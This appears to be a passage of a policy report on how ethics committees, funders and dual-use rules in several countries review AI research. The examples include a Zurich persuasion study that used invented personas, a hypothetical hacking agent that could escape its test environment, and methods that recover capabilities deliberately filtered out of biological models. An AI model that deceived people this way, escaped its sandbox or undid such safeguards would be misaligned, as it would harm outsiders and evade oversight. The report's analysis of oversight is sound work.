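The committee foresaw much of the trouble, and its advice on informing participants and following the platform's rules addressed what people later complained about. An American board could have made that advice a condition of approval. It would probably also have had jurisdiction, because the researchers interacted with people directly and deceived them without their prior agreement, which rules out the exemption for harmless interventions.

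But the power to refuse only helps if a committee uses it. The university still described the risks as minimal after hearing the moderators' complaint, so a committee with a binding vote might well have approved the study. The bioethicist Samia Hurst told Horizons she would have checked that a study without consent carried only the risks of daily life, that no other scientific method could answer the question, and that the knowledge was worth the downsides. In her view, researchers should also explain themselves to participants as soon as possible afterwards and let them withdraw their data. She would have required the moderators' permission too, just as researchers ask a school's administration before studying its pupils.

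Hurst thought the trauma therapist persona would probably have disqualified the study from the low-risk category, but admitted she might not have foreseen it. Any committee that reviews a plan before the work begins has this problem. It can read every question in a questionnaire in advance, but much of what a language model will show participants does not exist yet. A member of the Zurich team read each comment before it was posted, but let the false personas through. An outside reader, or an explicit ban on invented life experiences, might have stopped them.

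The advice the university reported also did not mention how others might use the findings. The draft describes in some detail how to build a system that is more persuasive than nearly all of the forum's members. A committee concerned only with participants could have ensured that everyone consented without considering whether to publish that description.

### Do boards know enough about AI?

American rules do not require a board to include anyone who understands computing. A board may invite a specialist when its members lack the expertise a project calls for, but the specialist cannot vote. The rules have also never required much technical scrutiny. Draft rules published in 1979 would have made boards judge whether a study's methods were appropriate, but many commenters objected, often because they thought boards lacked the expertise. The Department of Health and Human Services dropped the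 requirement from the final rules in 1981 and left the question to peer review and similar mechanisms. This arrangement works less well when the danger lies in a technical detail, such as whether an agent's test environment is connected to the internet.

Oxford has published one of the few accounts of a university examining how its own ethics committees handle AI. Kerasidou and colleagues report that the university began the review in 2023, as more projects used or developed AI, and held a half-day workshop in March 2024 for committee members and researchers from many fields. Participants generally agreed that the existing principles and procedures were a good basis for reviewing AI research. Their complaints were mostly about how quickly AI methods change and whether committees have the expertise to review them. The best technique for a study may change before the study starts, and a committee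 that approved one version may know nothing about the next.

Some participants had the opposite worry, that committees would treat every project involving AI as dangerous. Oxford's committees sort applications into low and high risk by asking about things like deception, vulnerable participants and possible harm to participants. A small group, often just the chair and staff, handles the low-risk ones. None of those questions would identify an AI system that threatens outsiders, but asking whether a project uses AI would flag far too many projects. The workshop therefore recommended working out which types of AI research are actually risky. It discussed, for example, adversarial learning, in which researchers attack a system or build a "bad" one to make a "good" one more robust. The student could similarly describe her hacking agent as a "bad" system built to make others more robust.

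The university is setting up a panel of AI specialists to advise its committees and a register of AI studies. It is also considering training for committee members and "rolling review", in which a committee would return to projects that are likely to change a lot. These measures address real weaknesses, but there is little evidence behind them. The workshop gathered opinions from people at one university and did not test whether committees spot dangerous applications. Kerasidou and colleagues also cite a 2022 report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, which found that many researchers and committees fall back on data-protection law when they lack guidance on AI. They may then reduce the ethics of a project to how it stores personal data.

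Oxford's experience also suggests that the American clause only partly explains why boards overlook harm to society. No such clause binds Oxford, and British committees are expected to consider a study's social value. Yet workshop participants found it hard to turn concerns about the wider effects of AI into recommendations. Kerasidou and colleagues suggest that funders, or the committees that control access to large datasets, may be better placed to judge those effects.

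## Have universities created reviews that consider harm to society?

In 2020, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which awards grants to the university's own professors, agreed to withhold the money until a panel called the Ethics and Society Review (ESR) had considered how each project might harm society. In *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*, Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) describe how they designed the panel and what happened in its first year. One of them is David Magnus, the bioethicist who concluded that AI's downstream effects are outside an ethics board's purview. The team tied the review to grants because most AI research at Stanford went ahead without an ethics board's review, while researchers are often looking for money.

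### How Stanford's review works

Applicants attach a statement of about one page to their proposal. In it, they describe the risks their research poses to the society it is aimed at, to groups within that society, and to the rest of the world. They then propose principles that people in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and explain how their own project will follow them. The organisers added this second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

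The review's instructions for applicants, *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, give the example of a new sensing algorithm that employers or authoritarian governments might use for surveillance. In the example, the researchers commit to a design that keeps all data on the user's own device, because people should control the systems that sense them.

HAI first judges the proposals on academic merit and sends the panel only those it wants to fund. At least two panel members read each proposal, one who knows the general field and one who brings a different perspective. The panel's professors came from nine departments, including computer science, medicine, anthropology and philosophy. Each reader writes comments for the applicants and gives the project a private score from 1 (no concern) to 5 (very concerned). The panel then meets to discuss the most worrying proposals and decides which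 applicants must reply. The first comments are anonymous, to avoid harming relations between colleagues, and the chairs handle the correspondence after that. The exchange takes one to two weeks, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*.

One of the larger proposals was for AI tutoring systems. The panel asked whether schools would use them to replace teachers, and whether the training data would include students from varied backgrounds. It also saw a problem in the plan to reward the software for keeping students engaged over the long term. Software trained this way might learn to concentrate on students who were likely to stay anyway and neglect those most likely to drop out, who are often poor. The panel accepted the researchers' promises to design for classrooms with a teacher present, test the system on diverse groups, and work with specialists in educational equity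 throughout.

If the two sides cannot agree, the panel can recommend against funding, but HAI's leadership makes the final decision. Bernstein and colleagues regard a negative recommendation as a last resort and want the panel to coach researchers rather than police them. Coaching did not come naturally to the professors, who tended to write as if they were reviewing a paper, and at least one wanted to veto several projects.

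### The first year

The panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. It sent back all six large proposals and ten of the seed proposals (29%), three of them more than once. It eventually supported all 41, but the approval rate doesn't show whether every project could be made acceptable or the panel was reluctant to refuse its colleagues.

Bernstein and colleagues also counted which risks came up in the 35 seed proposals. The panel's column includes only risks that the applicants had not mentioned.

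| Type of risk | Proposals where applicants raised it | Proposals where the panel added it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data or participants | 18 | 6 |
| Matters for an ethics board, such as consent | 14 | 6 |
| Leaving affected people out of the design | 13 | 8 |
| Dual use | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society generally | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |
| Tool failure or user error | 2 | 4 |

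The panel found something new in 26 of the 35 proposals, so it did more than check that applicants had filled in the form. Dual use came up in about half the proposals, counting both columns. The second row is a sign of confusion, since many applicants wrote about the safety of their study participants, which is the ethics board's responsibility.

The organisers then surveyed the lead researchers on the seed grants and got answers from 23 of the 35 projects. Every respondent was willing to go through the review again, though around a third would do so only if required. Some 58% said the review had influenced the design of their research. With so few answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from 37% to 77%, so the true share could well be a minority. Only six respondents had been asked to revise their statements, and four of them said the review had influenced their design.

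In interviews with researchers from 15 of the projects, four could name something they had changed. The panel's strong reaction led one engineering team, which was studying well-being in buildings, to consider reorganising its whole project around privacy. Another researcher heard about problems with data collection after the data had been collected. An engineer said that the prospect of embarrassment in front of the panel had made the team spend two hours thinking up bad uses for their technology, before the panel had read anything. Prompting researchers to do this themselves may be the review's most useful effect.

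This evidence is thin, as Bernstein and colleagues partly acknowledge. It comes from one university and consists mostly of what researchers said about themselves. The review's designers ran the evaluation, although they brought in outsiders to do the interviews. Nobody had measured the researchers' attitudes beforehand, and a few had applied for the grants because they liked the idea of an ethics review. Above all, the evaluation did not measure whether researchers kept their promises or avoided any harm. In the survey, 73% agreed that the review had made public criticism less likely, but a project can be dangerous even if nobody criticizes it.

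### What changed in five years

By November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth $67 million in total, from over 250 researchers. Stanford HAI (2024) gave these figures to the National Science Foundation, an American research funder that had asked for advice on handling the ethical risks of research. Bias was a risk in 80% of the institute's projects, misuse by motivated people in 61%, worsening inequality in 60%, and loss of privacy in 45%.

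The biggest change was to the guidance for applicants. In the first year, several complained that the instructions were too vague and that they did not know what to look for. One found it very difficult to find flaws in their own proposal. The organisers responded with a list of common risks, each with a sample principle and commitment.

One team proposed an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. While reading the review's examples, the researchers realised that someone could use the tool to design poisons. They offered to publicise its proper uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel thought that a tool so attractive to malicious users needed stronger protection. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate, and returned to the panel for more help. The panel had no ready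 answer either, and its organisers began work on a framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

Stanford HAI urged the National Science Foundation to adopt a similar review of harm to society. The foundation already makes applicants explain how their work could benefit society, so it could ask about harm in the same place. Adding one or two people to an existing review panel might take less time than setting up a separate process.

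The review is still running. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* offers about 25 grants of up to $75,000 each and requires applicants to submit a one-page statement. The panel's recommendations are one of seven selection criteria. According to The Stanford Daily, the review has also begun to extend beyond HAI's grants, and some researchers have voluntarily asked for advice on projects.

### The Ada Lovelace Institute's diagnosis

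Stanford's panel was an exception. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022) examined ethics committees in universities and companies, drawing on earlier studies, workshops with 42 people from AI and data science institutions, and eight expert interviews. It found that committees focused on how researchers treated their subjects and did not assess the broader effects of the work. Members were often unpaid and lacked the time or training to review AI projects properly. They reviewed each project once, before it began, although many risks became apparent only later. Committees had approved image-recognition systems whose developers claimed could identify homosexuality or criminality.

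The institute recommended that committees ask for statements about societal impact, as Stanford's panel did. It also recommended that they review high-risk projects more than once, for example when researchers collect data and again before they publish, and it wanted funders to pay for the extra work.

Some of what the report recommended has since happened. Oxford is setting up a panel of AI specialists and considering repeated reviews, and China has made ethics review compulsory for some AI research that has no human participants. But the American rule on long-range effects is unchanged, and the dangers have changed. The workshops took place in May 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, and the report's examples are mostly systems that discriminate, monitor people or spread false information. A committee that followed all the report's advice would be much better at spotting a biased classifier,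 but might still not know what to ask about an agent that can break into computers.

### Germany's advisory committees

Germany has a large network of committees that consider the misuse of research. Its main research funder, the DFG, and its national academy of sciences, the Leopoldina, set up a joint committee about a decade ago to oversee the handling of "security-relevant research". It advises the two organisations and supports local committees, known by the German initials KEF, at universities and research institutes. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert (2024), in *Scientific Freedom and Security Interests in Times of Geopolitical Polarisation*, count at least 122 local committees or similar bodies, which advise more than 300 institutions.

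Research is security-relevant if someone could misuse its results to harm human dignity, life, health, freedom, property, the environment or peaceful coexistence. It is "of concern" if the misuse could follow directly and the damage could be significant. These definitions apply to every field, including AI, and to research without human participants. Developing a hacking agent would be security-relevant, because criminals could use the agent directly against other people's property.

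The German committees have less power than this broad remit suggests, because they advise researchers, who remain responsible for deciding whether to go ahead. Germany's constitution protects freedom of research, and the DFG and the Leopoldina present the committees as a way for scientists to regulate themselves. The committees also rely heavily on researchers to bring them cases. Justus Liebig University Giessen, for example, has a permanent committee and a procedure for researchers to report possible security problems in their own projects.

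Few cases reach the committees. In four surveys covering 2016 to 2023, the joint committee learned of at least 124, or about one per committee over the eight years. Nine ended in a clearly negative opinion. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert conclude that research of concern is a rare exception in universities, but it is also possible that researchers do not recognise the danger or do not report it. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert also say that many institutions have not made the work continuous, that procedures often lack visibility and acceptance, and that committees can lose the expertise they have gained.

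Stanford's figures make the second explanation more plausible. When every applicant had to answer the question, misuse came up in 61% of projects. This number is not directly comparable with the German one, because Stanford counted any misuse worth mentioning, however remote, and most of those projects would never have needed a German committee. Even so, a system that relies on researchers to report themselves will miss those who have not thought about misuse, and Stanford's panel kept finding such researchers.

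The German joint committee's mandate now runs until 2030, according to the Leopoldina. The DFG's *Wissenschaftliche Selbstregulierung und Sicherheitsverantwortung* (2026) announced that the committee had produced another report on self-regulation and security.

### The European Union's grant conditions

The European Commission has more power over the projects it pays for. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes the procedure in the EU research programme that ended in 2020. Every applicant filled in a checklist of ethical issues. Proposals in line for funding then went through an ethics review, usually after experts had scored the science. At the European Research Council, which funds individual researchers' ideas, staff first decided whether a proposal with no obvious issue needed a full screening. In the programme for research training and mobility,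 most successful proposals went to screening automatically. At least two outside experts did each screening, and serious or complex cases got a deeper assessment.

Horizon Europe, the current programme, has kept this basic design. The regulation that established it requires the Commission to reject or terminate ethically unacceptable projects. The Commission can therefore act after the work has started, while Stanford's review is designed to take place before the money is released.

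The checklist now has a section on AI, with questions such as whether a system could discriminate against people, influence human decisions, or have negative social or environmental effects. Questions about misuse of the results are mainly in a separate security section. This division makes sense administratively, since judging whether a tool would help a criminal takes different expertise from judging whether it is fair. But it also means that an ethics expert can approve the AI part of a proposal without considering whether the system could be used in an attack. Like Stanford's review, the procedure covers only research that the funder supports, so it does not apply to a European student who runs a downloaded model on spare computing time without that funding.

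### China's compulsory review

China requires ethics review of some research, whether or not a grant funds it. Under the *Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (Trial)*, in force since December 2023, universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies must set up an ethics committee if they do ethically sensitive work in fields such as AI, medicine and the life sciences. The rules cover research on people and animals, and other research that could endanger health, the environment or public order. A committee must have at least seven members, and it can refuse a project or demand changes. It must also check on approved projects, normally at least once a year.

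Some work needs a second review by outside experts, which a government department or local authority arranges after the university's own committee has approved the project. The national list includes three kinds of AI development:

- systems combining humans and machines that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
- algorithms and applications that can mobilise public opinion or guide social attitudes
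- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health

In August 2025 the industry ministry published draft measures specifically for AI, which kept these three categories for expert re-review. They also proposed service centres that could carry out reviews for institutions without a suitable committee.

On paper, this is the strongest of the four systems. It applies whether or not a project is funded, it can stop the work, and it requires later checks. An experiment like the one in Zurich would probably have needed expert re-review, because its purpose was to change people's opinions. It is less clear whether a hacking agent would need one. The agent is highly autonomous, but the third category seems aimed at systems such as vehicles and medical systems, where a wrong decision injures someone.

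The second category also shows why some academics distrust societal-harm review. A government that controls political speech has its own reasons to examine any program that could mobilise the public. A committee applying this rule could block a tool that helps citizens organise as easily as one that spreads lies. Pool and Pattullo worried about this kind of power when they fought American ethics boards in the 1970s. Outsiders cannot easily judge how strictly Chinese universities apply the rules.

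### What a funder can and cannot reach

Unlike voluntary advice, a review attached to a grant requires even people who have never thought about ethics to take part. Almost none of the Stanford researchers interviewed had been through a structured review of this kind before. The review also comes early, when the design is still easy to change.

But HAI's review misses anyone who does not need the grant. Only faculty members can lead a project funded by HAI's seed grants, and the student in the hypothetical project works under a grant that her adviser already holds. Even if that grant had come from HAI, the panel would have read the adviser's original proposal, written before the student had the idea of training a hacking agent. Her 6,000 GPU-hours would cost about €12,000 at the cloud price used earlier, but a computing allocation would provide them free. The Stanford Daily mentions fellowships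 and small grants in ethics for graduate students who do not apply to HAI, but these offer discussion and education, and nobody has to take part in them before starting an experiment.

Bernstein and colleagues rely on this gap when they defend the review against the charge that it threatens academic freedom. They point out that researchers who dislike the panel's decision can look for money elsewhere. This is a fair answer while only one institute at one university runs such a review, but they are also admitting that a determined researcher can get around it. If every funder adopted the same process, the gap would shrink and the defence would weaken, and Bernstein and colleagues accept that they would then have to think again.

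Most of the surveyed researchers who had gone through the review agreed that the panel should be able to reject proposals, and only one disagreed, mildly. Doubts came up in the interviews, mainly from engineers. One argued that research may be all the more important to do if its outcome raises ethical concerns. The student who wants to show what an attacker could do with an open-weight model could say the same, because a panel that refused every project with a dangerous result would leave that question to attackers. This is a good argument for running the experiment, though a much weaker one for releasing the agent afterwards.

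Projects also change after they are funded. Bernstein and colleagues planned to have researchers report each year on anything that affected their original statement. The 2026 seed grants last a year and require a final report thirty days after they end. The report must cover findings, impact, future plans and publications, but the call does not require researchers to say whether they did what they promised the panel. A student who switched from finding software flaws to exploiting them midway through the year would have no obvious point at which to report the change.

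Misuse is harder to address than bias, even when the panel anticipates it, because it depends on what other people do later. A researcher who worries about bias can recruit more varied participants, test the system on different groups and publish the results. One Stanford team wanted to build models that analyse remote-sensing data for environmental purposes, and recognised that authoritarian states could use them for mass surveillance. The researchers said that such states already had the resources to build their own models, and promised to stick to environmental uses. The panel objected that naming a danger does nothing to prevent it, but let the project proceed without asking for a response. Another team was developing a way to detect stress at work, which an employer could use to spy on staff. It promised to explain the importance of its privacy features in every paper.

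These promises bind only the researchers. An employer who wants to monitor staff can copy the method and leave out the privacy features. For an open-weight hacking agent, the most important commitment would be to restrict who can download it. A panel could ask for that before releasing the money, but someone would have to check whether the researchers had complied at the end of the project, when the grant has been spent and the panel has lost its leverage.

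The panel may also lack the right expertise. The interests that Bernstein and colleagues list for its first members include race, gender, medical ethics, social networks, robotics and the history of technology, but not computer security. Stanford HAI advises examining a technology in the setting where people will use it. That worked well for a proposed cancer-diagnosis tool, because the panel could foresee insurers using it to deny claims. But a hacking agent has no particular setting, because it works wherever the vulnerable software is running.

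Both kinds of review can miss accidents that happen during research. Under the Ethics and Society Review's instructions, ethics boards handle risks that arise during the research, and the panel handles those that arise after it is complete. The instructions would therefore not prompt the student to mention that her agent might damage a stranger's computer during a test, and an ethics board would not consider that risk either.

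## Do dual-use rules reach university AI research?

The strictest American rules on research that could hurt outsiders are in biology. A biologist who applies for federal money must first state in writing whether the experiment could make a germ more dangerous. If the answer is false, both the biologist and the university can lose their funding. Ethics boards have no comparable rule. But the biology rules cover physical material, so a university team that uses AI to design such material can stay outside them as long as the design remains a file on a computer.

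### How biology came to have its own rules

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, held a workshop in 2025 on sharing computational biology research safely. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University explained there that after the anthrax letters of 2001, a National Academies committee identified seven kinds of research that could make biological weapons easier to develop, and the government set up a biosecurity advisory board (National Academies, *Context on In Silico Research and Biosecurity*, 2025).

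In 2011, two research teams submitted papers on H5N1 bird flu viruses that they had altered to spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use as stand-ins for people. The board recommended withholding details of the mutations, while a World Health Organization panel supported full publication. The National Academies' *Potential Solutions and Considerations for Implementation* (2025), another part of the workshop's proceedings, reports that the journals did not follow the board's advice. The government issued its first policy on dual-use biology in 2012 and added to it in 2014, 2017 and 2024.

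### The policy of July 2026

The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced all of these. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". This means work with a biological agent (such as a microbe, a toxin or a component of one) that could seriously harm society and that aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes:

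- making the agent more harmful
- weakening immunity to it or the effect of a vaccine
- making it resist treatment or evade detection
- making it hardier or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

The harm can be to public health, farming, the economy, national security or the environment, and can come from dangerous information as well as an escaped microbe. So in this one field, the government requires universities to review research for harm to society, a kind of review it tells ethics boards to avoid.

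Before applying for federal money, the principal investigator decides whether the work meets the definition and attests to the answer in writing. If the work might meet it, the investigator weighs the risks and benefits with the university's institutional review entity, a committee of at least five people who know enough biology to judge the work and have no conflict of interest in it. When an agency is considering the project for funding, the investigator and the committee must also write a full assessment and a plan for changing the experiment so that it cannot become the prohibited kind. Both documents go to a single national review body, whose members come from fields including microbiology, cybersecurity and law enforcement. The body should make a recommendation within 90 days if practicable, and the agency then decides.

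After the funding arrives, the university's committee must confirm at least once a year that the investigator is following the plan. If the work starts to look like prohibited research, the investigator must stop immediately and tell the university and the agency within 24 hours.

An investigator or university that breaks the rules can lose current federal grants and become ineligible for life sciences funding for up to five years. The policy also makes compliance "material" to federal payments, a term from the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. A university that lies about its compliance could therefore face a lawsuit.

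Like Germany's local committees, the system depends heavily on researchers recognising the danger in their own work. But funding agencies must look for risky proposals that investigators have missed, and the national body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. A researcher could avoid Stanford's panel by finding a private sponsor, but that alone does not exempt a biologist from these rules. A university that receives any federal life sciences money must evaluate all its life sciences research against the definitions, and report risky projects to its main federal funder even if another sponsor pays for them. An institution that takes no federal money is only encouraged to do the same.

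Much of this system is still new or unfinished. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research, explained the timetable in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Agencies had until mid-October to set up the national body and until mid-November to publish guidance. Projects already flagged as possibly dangerous would stay paused in the meantime. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still told institutions to watch for the guidance.

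The dual-use policy is unclear in places. The CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, notes that one passage requires a review entity only at institutions whose work could be dangerous, while another requires one at any institution with federal life sciences funding. Even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear that the vague wording will make it harder to tell which studies the government will support, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

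### Why a computer model falls outside

The policy counts bioinformatics as a life science, so a computational biologist who wants federal money has to make the same attestation as everyone else. The biologist will nearly always be able to answer that the work is not dangerous research, because dangerous research must involve a biological agent, and a model is not one. The U.S. government also says that purely computational research "is not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern", even when researchers use software to design new agents.

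Entities of concern are countries the government distrusts, and institutions and individuals outside the United States that it has listed. The government could therefore fund a model at one university and refuse to fund an identical one because of who is building it and where.

Laboratory work can bring a project back under the policy. Suppose a university team trains a model to predict how a virus might evolve. It can publish the paper and release the model without going through the national review. If it then asks for funding to make and test one of the predicted viruses, the policy applies to that proposal as it would to any other experiment with a potentially dangerous virus. But if a company with no federal funding downloaded the model and did the laboratory work instead, the policy might not cover either the team or the company.

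There is a reasonable argument for applying dual-use rules only to laboratory work. Lynda Stuart, who co-chaired a National Academies study of AI in biology, told the workshop that AI designs are hypotheses on a computer and become a worry only when someone transfers them to the physical world. Researchers still have to filter the designs and test them in a laboratory, which she thought limited the risk for now. Gronvall warned that restrictions also have drawbacks. H5N1 is now circulating in birds and cows, and she said that scientists know too little about it partly because it has been so hard to research.

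Sara Del Valle of Los Alamos National Laboratory was more worried. She told the same workshop that "powerful biological designs and threats may not come from nature, but from code", and that the tools for simulating biology are developing faster than the norms for sharing them. Her point matters more for models than for most research, because a released model stays available as laboratory work gets easier. Stuart's argument also depends on someone checking the physical step.

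The government is tightening that step separately. NIH guidance from November 2026 requires recipients of federal funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that follow a national screening policy, with a deadline of July 2027. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that technology executives and scientists, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, have asked lawmakers to require screening of online orders for synthetic DNA.

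University biosafety committees are unlikely to take on the computational work. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace the guidelines that these committees have followed for nearly 50 years. The new policy would cover other biological hazards, such as natural germs and toxins, as well as altered genetic material. But according to NIH's summary of changes (2026), the draft applies only to research "in laboratory settings". The July policy's only commitment on AI itself is that the White House science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments.

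### An institute that wrote its own rule

The 2024 policy's requirements did not cover purely computational research either, but the policy encouraged institutions to oversee such work themselves. The Van Andel Institute, a biomedical research centre in Michigan, made this oversight mandatory. Its *Dual Use Research of Concern* (2025) applied from January 2025 to computational work on any pathogen or toxin on a list of 95 entries, or on its components.

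Researchers could usually start such work without permission. They needed approval if experts would expect a "non-trivial likelihood" of any of nine outcomes, which resemble the seven in the 2026 policy. In that case, the principal investigator had to notify the vice president for research protections and wait for a decision. The vice president would consult the biosafety committee, the export controls committee and others as needed, and try to decide within 60 days. Researchers on approved projects had to follow a written plan for reducing the risks and report on it every year. Breaking the rule could lead to dismissal.

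This seems practical for a small institution, since it relies on one administrator and existing committees. Its main limit is its reliance on a list, because a general-purpose model trained on DNA from thousands of species might not count as research involving any particular pathogen, even if somebody could later use it to study one. The rule also has the familiar weakness that the investigator must notice the problem first.

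Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, object to tests of this kind. They say that government policies have too often left non-experts to apply vague standards, such as whether a result is "reasonably anticipated", and they would prefer technical rules that leave little to local opinion. The 2026 policy instead relies less on lists of pathogens and more on judgement about consequences, and its definition of dangerous research is worded almost identically to Van Andel's. This makes the policy less likely to miss a dangerous agent that is not on a list, but it also leads to more argument about borderline cases.

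Institutions with far more security experience find these judgements hard too. Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore, the nuclear weapons laboratory, told the National Academies workshop that the laboratory was extending its dual-use reviews to computational research. He said it definitely did not have the tools or policies to make systematic and consistent decisions about releasing data and models.

### How many biological AI tools have safeguards?

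Many of the best-known biological AI tools came from universities. David Baker's group at the University of Washington developed several influential ones, including ProteinMPNN, RFdiffusion (which generates new protein structures) and RoseTTAFold (which predicts the structures of existing proteins). The academic share of all such tools is harder to establish reliably.

Academic tools also tend to be easier to get than commercial ones. Steph Guerra, who led a RAND report on safeguards against biological weapons, said in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that drug and biotechnology companies already restrict access to many of their tools and data because they are proprietary. She was more concerned about open-source tools and data, including those from academia and research institutes. She also said that AI had not yet crossed most dangerous thresholds in biology.

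Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers a large catalogue of specialised biological models and general language models. About 58% of the models have openly available code for running them, and 46% share their training data. Only 3.2% have any documented safeguard, but the share is 95% among frontier language models and 1.4% among the other models.

The 1.4% figure counts only documented safeguards, so it misses any that developers did not write about. More importantly, many biological models may not need a safeguard because they do nothing that would help an attacker. Judging how serious the gap is would require knowing how many of the dangerous models lack protection, and few people have measured which models are dangerous. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* criticizes this lack of measurement and says that a catalogue can record a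 model's size and whether its developer reports safeguards, but not necessarily what the model can do. People with the skills to run such tests are scarce, and many are either still training at universities or earning large salaries in industry. RAND is developing an observatory to track the tools, described in *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, but this too relies on reviews of published literature.

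### Leaving dangerous data out

When a university releases a model for download, users run it on their own machines, so the university cannot filter their questions or the model's answers, as a company can when it runs its model as an online service. Academic developers who want a safeguard therefore have to build it into the model, for example by leaving data about dangerous pathogens out of its training.

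The evidence suggests that leaving viruses out of a biological model's training data limits its capabilities with viruses to a degree. Bloomfield and colleagues review two cases. ESM3's developers excluded viral proteins from the protein model's training data, and it then performed noticeably worse on tests involving viruses. Evo 2's developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants, and the genome model did poorly at predicting how mutations would affect viruses that infect people.

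But the protection may not last once others have the model. Some of the same researchers trained Evo 2 further on the type of data its developers had excluded, and it got better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that harmful knowledge may also persist inside a filtered model and that common techniques can recover it. Filtering therefore makes a model less useful to someone who runs it as released, but is a much weaker barrier against a skilled person willing to work on it.

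Stuart told the workshop that even when filtering works, a model trained without the data is less useful for developing treatments and vaccines. She doubted that filtering would stop a malicious user who could retrain the model on other data. How much filtering helps depends on whether that user can get the data, so some researchers now want to control access to it.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls at a conference marking the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar meeting, where scientists had agreed on precautions for genetic engineering. Bloomfield and colleagues have since proposed sorting pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, based on what an AI model could learn from the data. The levels are numbered like laboratory biosafety levels but are otherwise unrelated to them.

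| Level | Type of data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Open |
| 1 | Basic data on viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with records of who used the data |
| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with a verified identity |
| 3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect people | Approval of the particular use |
| 4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses with more dangerous traits than known natural strains | Screening in advance and the closest monitoring |

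At the top two levels, researchers would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system that holds the data. They would run their programs there instead of downloading the data, and staff would check the results before releasing them. A researcher could train a model there but could not take away the parameters if the data were highly hazardous. Health researchers already use systems like this, including OpenSAFELY, which lets them analyse medical records in England. Such systems have not yet had to support very large AI training runs, so academic clusters might need secure sections. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared platform so that small laboratories can comply.

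The proposal would also create a national board to write the rules. Principal investigators would classify their data before collecting any, and an oversight committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline. Researchers could appeal to a neutral body. Unlike earlier American rules on dual-use research, the new rules would apply to everyone, whether or not they take government money.

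Controlling data is attractive because new pathogen data is expensive to produce and takes expertise, while computing power and programming skill are widely available. The scheme would cover only new data, though, because nobody can withdraw what is already public. It also rests on the assumption that the most dangerous abilities come from experiments measuring what a virus does, rather than from genetic sequences alone. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already use sequences alone to predict how well viruses will survive and spread. If future models learn enough from the sequences already available, the scheme will need revision. The researchers also want tests of how much each type of data adds to a model's abilities, which would help show whether the scheme's levels are in the right order.

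Another approach is to control the finished tools. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), recommends that developers assess the risk of each tool and verify the users of the riskier ones. It suggests that funders offer free or cheap computing to developers who host their models this way. That could matter a lot to academics, since posting a file costs almost nothing, while running a service costs money for as long as people use it. Brase was sceptical of tiered access because a developer loses control of a tool once anybody has it. His objection is strongest for downloads, since a hosted tool can stay on the developer's computers, although its users still keep its output.

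These are all still proposals. For now, university groups mostly use their own judgement when deciding whether to filter their data or restrict their models.

### Export controls

Universities' legal duties about sensitive technology come mainly from export controls, which the 2026 biology policy leaves in force. The Export Administration Regulations, the main American rules for civilian technology with military uses, require a licence to send certain items, software and technical knowledge to certain countries. They can also apply when nothing crosses a border. If a professor in Ohio shows controlled source code to a student from abroad, the law may treat this as an export to the student's home country, known as a "deemed export".

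Most university research falls outside these rules because they exclude fundamental research. Research counts as fundamental if it is in science, engineering or mathematics, its results are ordinarily published and shared widely, and the researchers have not accepted restrictions on it for commercial or national security reasons. The exclusion covers knowledge and software the research produces, so a group can usually discuss its findings with foreign colleagues and put them online. It does not cover equipment, so shipping an advanced chip to a partner abroad may still require a licence.

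The idea behind the exclusion dates from the Cold War, when officials worried that open research was helping the Soviet Union build missiles. Gronvall told the National Academies workshop that a committee studied the problem in 1982 and concluded that the United States would be safer demonstrating its scientific achievements openly than keeping them secret. President Reagan made open fundamental research national policy in 1985.

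A project qualifies for the exclusion by being open, so a team that intends to publish everything faces little risk under export law, even if its AI research is dangerous. If a funder makes the team keep a model secret for security reasons, the team may lose the exclusion and need a licence to share the model with its own foreign members. Universities thus have a legal reason to resist some restrictions that would make a risky project safer. Columbia refuses to control access to information under security regulations, which protects academic freedom and also helps keep its research within the exclusion.

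Export controls can reduce danger by keeping a sensitive technology from a hostile government. But an official deciding whether to grant a licence judges the technology, its destination and its likely use, and does not have to consider whether an AI agent could escape its test environment in a domestic lab.

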